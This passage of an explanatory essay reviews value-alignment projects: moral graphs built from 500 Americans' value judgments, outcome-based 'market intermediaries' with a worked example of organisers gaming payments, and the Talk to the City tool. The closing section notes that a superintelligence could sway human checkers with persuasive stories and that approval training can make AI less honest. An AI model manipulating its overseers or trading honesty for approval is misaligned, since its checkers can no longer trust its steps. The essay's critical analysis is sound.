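5. If a majority thinks so, the graph gets an arrow from the old value to the new one, labelled with the situation in which it applies.
6. PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by the links between them, ranks the values for each situation.

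Suppose ten people judge that listening to the girl is wiser than lecturing her, and ten others judge that helping her reach her own decision is wiser than listening. In a simple count, listening and helping tie with ten votes each. With its usual settings, PageRank gives lecturing 18 per cent of the total score, listening 34 per cent and helping 47 per cent. Helping comes first because it was judged wiser than listening, which was itself judged wiser than lecturing. This assumes that if helping is wiser than listening, and listening wiser than lecturing, then helping is wiser than lecturing. The study found some support for this assumption, but Klingefjord and colleagues want more research.

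They tried the method on 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Half of them finished within 15 minutes. The trial produced a graph with 85 values and 100 arrows. The interviews produced a values card for 97 per cent of participants, and 89.1 per cent felt the process represented them well. About 75 per cent said they had gained respect for the other participants.

Klingefjord and colleagues also showed people their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise. Of those asked, 89 per cent thought their value had a fair place in the graph. Edelman and colleagues later reported this result as 89 per cent agreeing that both the process and its output were fair, a broader claim than the question supports.

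The graph may also give more weight to experience. In 60 conversations, participants mentioned that they had had or considered an abortion. The value they expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. The method's designers hoped for this result, but it covers only one value on one question.

A more serious problem is that GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. Participants may have agreed because the story was persuasive, a danger Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers could test this by showing other participants a story in which the same person changes in the opposite direction.

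The method is also less neutral than it looks. Some participants first said that the girl should not have an abortion because the Bible forbids it. On reflection, they said they cared about things like whether she could consult trusted mentors with more life experience. A believer might object that the second answer leaves out the Bible's authority, which was the whole reason for the first. But participants whose first messages were the most ideological felt just as well represented as everyone else.

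### Paying suppliers for results

A moral graph gives a company no reason to use it. The Meaning Alignment Institute, where Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman work, has a separate proposal for changing what companies earn. Its *Market Intermediaries* (June 2025) describes AI agents that would negotiate for large groups of customers and pay suppliers according to how much those customers benefit.

Some businesses already work this way. Airlines can pay for maintenance based on whether their aircraft can fly on schedule, and some health insurers pay for patients' health rather than for each treatment. These results are fairly cheap to measure. The institute expects AI to make it cheap to interview people about less tangible benefits, such as whether an assistant has improved their lives.

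An intermediary would have five parts. For car repairs, they would work like this:

- an assessor asks drivers what they want and later checks whether they got it;
- a bundler groups drivers with similar cars or needs;
- a contract builder sets a minimum and maximum price, depending on how long the cars keep running;
- a central mechanism assigns each group to a garage, based on its bid and its past results;
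- a source of finance supports the garage until the results are known.

The institute planned to try the idea on social events. In its funding proposal, *LLM Market Intermediaries*, the intermediary would have $100 to spend for each of 200 participants on events that suited them. Organisers would receive the money only if participants reported a meaningful and positive experience.

Suppose an organiser spends $600 on a dinner for 20 people and receives $50 for each guest who says they had a good evening.

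| What the organiser does | Good reports | Payment | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds a dull dinner | 8 | $400 | $600 | −$200 |
| Holds a good dinner | 15 | $750 | $600 | $150 |
| Holds a good dinner and gives $10 for each good report | 20 | $1,000 | $800 | $200 |
| Holds a good dinner but invites only outgoing people | 19 | $950 | $600 | $350 |

Paying the organiser for results is better than selling $50 tickets, because with tickets the organiser would earn as much from a dull dinner as from a good one. But the organiser would earn more by bribing the guests than by holding an honest dinner, and would earn the most by turning away lonely people, who may need the company most. Guests could also cheat if they got back any money the organiser didn't earn, since each could gain $50 by claiming to have been bored.

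The intermediary could measure how much each guest's social life improved over several months. This would make bribery harder and give organisers a reason to invite lonely people, but a guest's social life also depends on many other things. A reader of the proposal made a similar point about gyms, which can't make members turn up and exercise.

The Meaning Alignment Institute recognises that suppliers might bribe customers and that customers might misreport. It cites Holmström and Milgrom's warning that people shift their effort back to whatever is easy to measure if checking results costs too much. It also wants intermediaries to be audited non-profits that compete with one another, to guard against them serving their own interests.

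The trial was due to start in summer 2025, but the funding proposal later moved it to the autumn. In August 2025, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Looking for testers for a Social App* asked for volunteers to try an app that suggests activities for friends. The contracts with suppliers were to come later. The institute had posted no results on its blog by December 2025.

Even a successful trial might be hard to interpret. The comparison group would spend their own money, while the other participants would have $100 to spend. People might prefer the intermediary partly because it gave them a free evening out.

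### The AI Objectives Institute

The AI Objectives Institute also works on AI and institutions together, but has concentrated on tools that help groups make decisions. Its fundraising page, *AI Objectives Institute*, describes its subject as "large-scale systems, including AI, markets, and bureaucracies". Eckersley wrote that the group was trying hard to avoid a political agenda and wanted advice from people with different politics. After Eckersley died in September 2022, Deger Turan, an AI entrepreneur, took over, according to IAPP's *AI Objectives Institute looks to course correct AI development* (2023).

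In an introduction to its research, the AI Objectives Institute says that solutions to problems in technical systems may also work in social systems, and vice versa. It planned a prototype of the Open Agency Architecture, which would divide a problem among limited, verified components. Some components would be human and others AI, and people would oversee the connections between them. The institute does not try to build more powerful models.

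The AI Objectives Institute's best-known product is Talk to the City, a free tool that uses language models to sort long answers from surveys or interviews into groups of similar opinions. Policymakers can explore the opinions on a map, and an early version let them chat with an AI that represented each group. Pol.is, by contrast, works with short statements. In *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Turan argued that democratic input has to go beyond the length of a tweet.

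Organisations have used the tool outside research studies. The project's page, *Talk to the City*, lists reports on a 2023 public consultation in Taiwan about generative AI and on interviews with activists in Michigan. The institute's PL Network profile also mentions work with Taiwan's digital ministry and the Mina Foundation. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute announced a $500,000 grant for Talk to the City and another project, Moral Mirror (*AI Objectives Institute*, 2023).

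The tool was still at an early "alpha" stage after eight months of pilot studies, according to the AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* (2024). The Civic Tech Field Guide's directory of such projects, *Deliberation*, still listed it as active in July 2026.

*How AI can be used to inform policymaking?* argues that tools like this could start a virtuous circle in which better collective decisions lead to better control of AI. That depends on whether institutions act on what they learn. The Australian government kept Robodebt going despite clear public complaints, and a better summary of those complaints would probably have made little difference unless a court had also intervened.

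### Who decides which values count?

Each project invites the public to contribute but leaves important choices to the organisers. Huang and colleagues wrote the first 21 statements and decided how much agreement a principle needed. Klingefjord and colleagues chose the three questions and wrote the instructions for GPT-4. Both studies included only Americans, although people all over the world use this kind of AI system. The organisers published many of these choices, so critics can at least dispute them.

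Conflicts of interest are a harder problem. Klingefjord and colleagues think many disagreements are misunderstandings that careful interviews can clear up. They left a comparison out of the graph when people still disagreed about it, which happened about 4 per cent of the time. They accept that some questions are about who wins and who loses, for which they suggest voting or separate AI models. But many institutional harms involve this kind of conflict. The parcel company and the residents of the quiet street may understand each other and still disagree about where the vans should go.

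### Why would powerful companies agree?

AI companies are willing to support experiments. OpenAI funded the moral graph study, and Anthropic staff helped run the one on public constitutions. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes how Meta, Microsoft, PayPal and other firms worked with Stanford researchers to ask 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents. The companies could still decide for themselves what to do with the answers.

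A public constitution is fairly easy for a company to accept, because the model performed about as well with it as without it, but giving up revenue is much harder. The social network in the earlier example earned 60p more from an evening of videos than from a phone call between friends. An intermediary would therefore have to pay the network more than 60p for each such call, or persuade enough users to threaten to leave. Edelman and colleagues also suggest heavier taxes on businesses that harm people. This could work without the companies' consent, but it needs a government that can resist their lobbying.

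Intermediaries also need customers with money. If AI took over most paid work, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, the intermediaries would lose bargaining power just when people most needed it.

### Would they bind more capable AI?

A good description of human values does not make an AI pursue them. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on their graph to later work. They hope even a superintelligence could use such a graph. The AI would propose new values, and people would check each step, as the participants did when they judged whether someone in a story had become wiser.

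This only works if people can recognise a bad step. GPT-4's stories may already have swayed some participants, and a superintelligence could write much more persuasive ones. El and Zou's experiments also suggest that training an AI to win people's approval can make it less honest. Moral graphs might therefore help decide what a superintelligence should aim for, but people would need some other way to make sure it was telling the truth.
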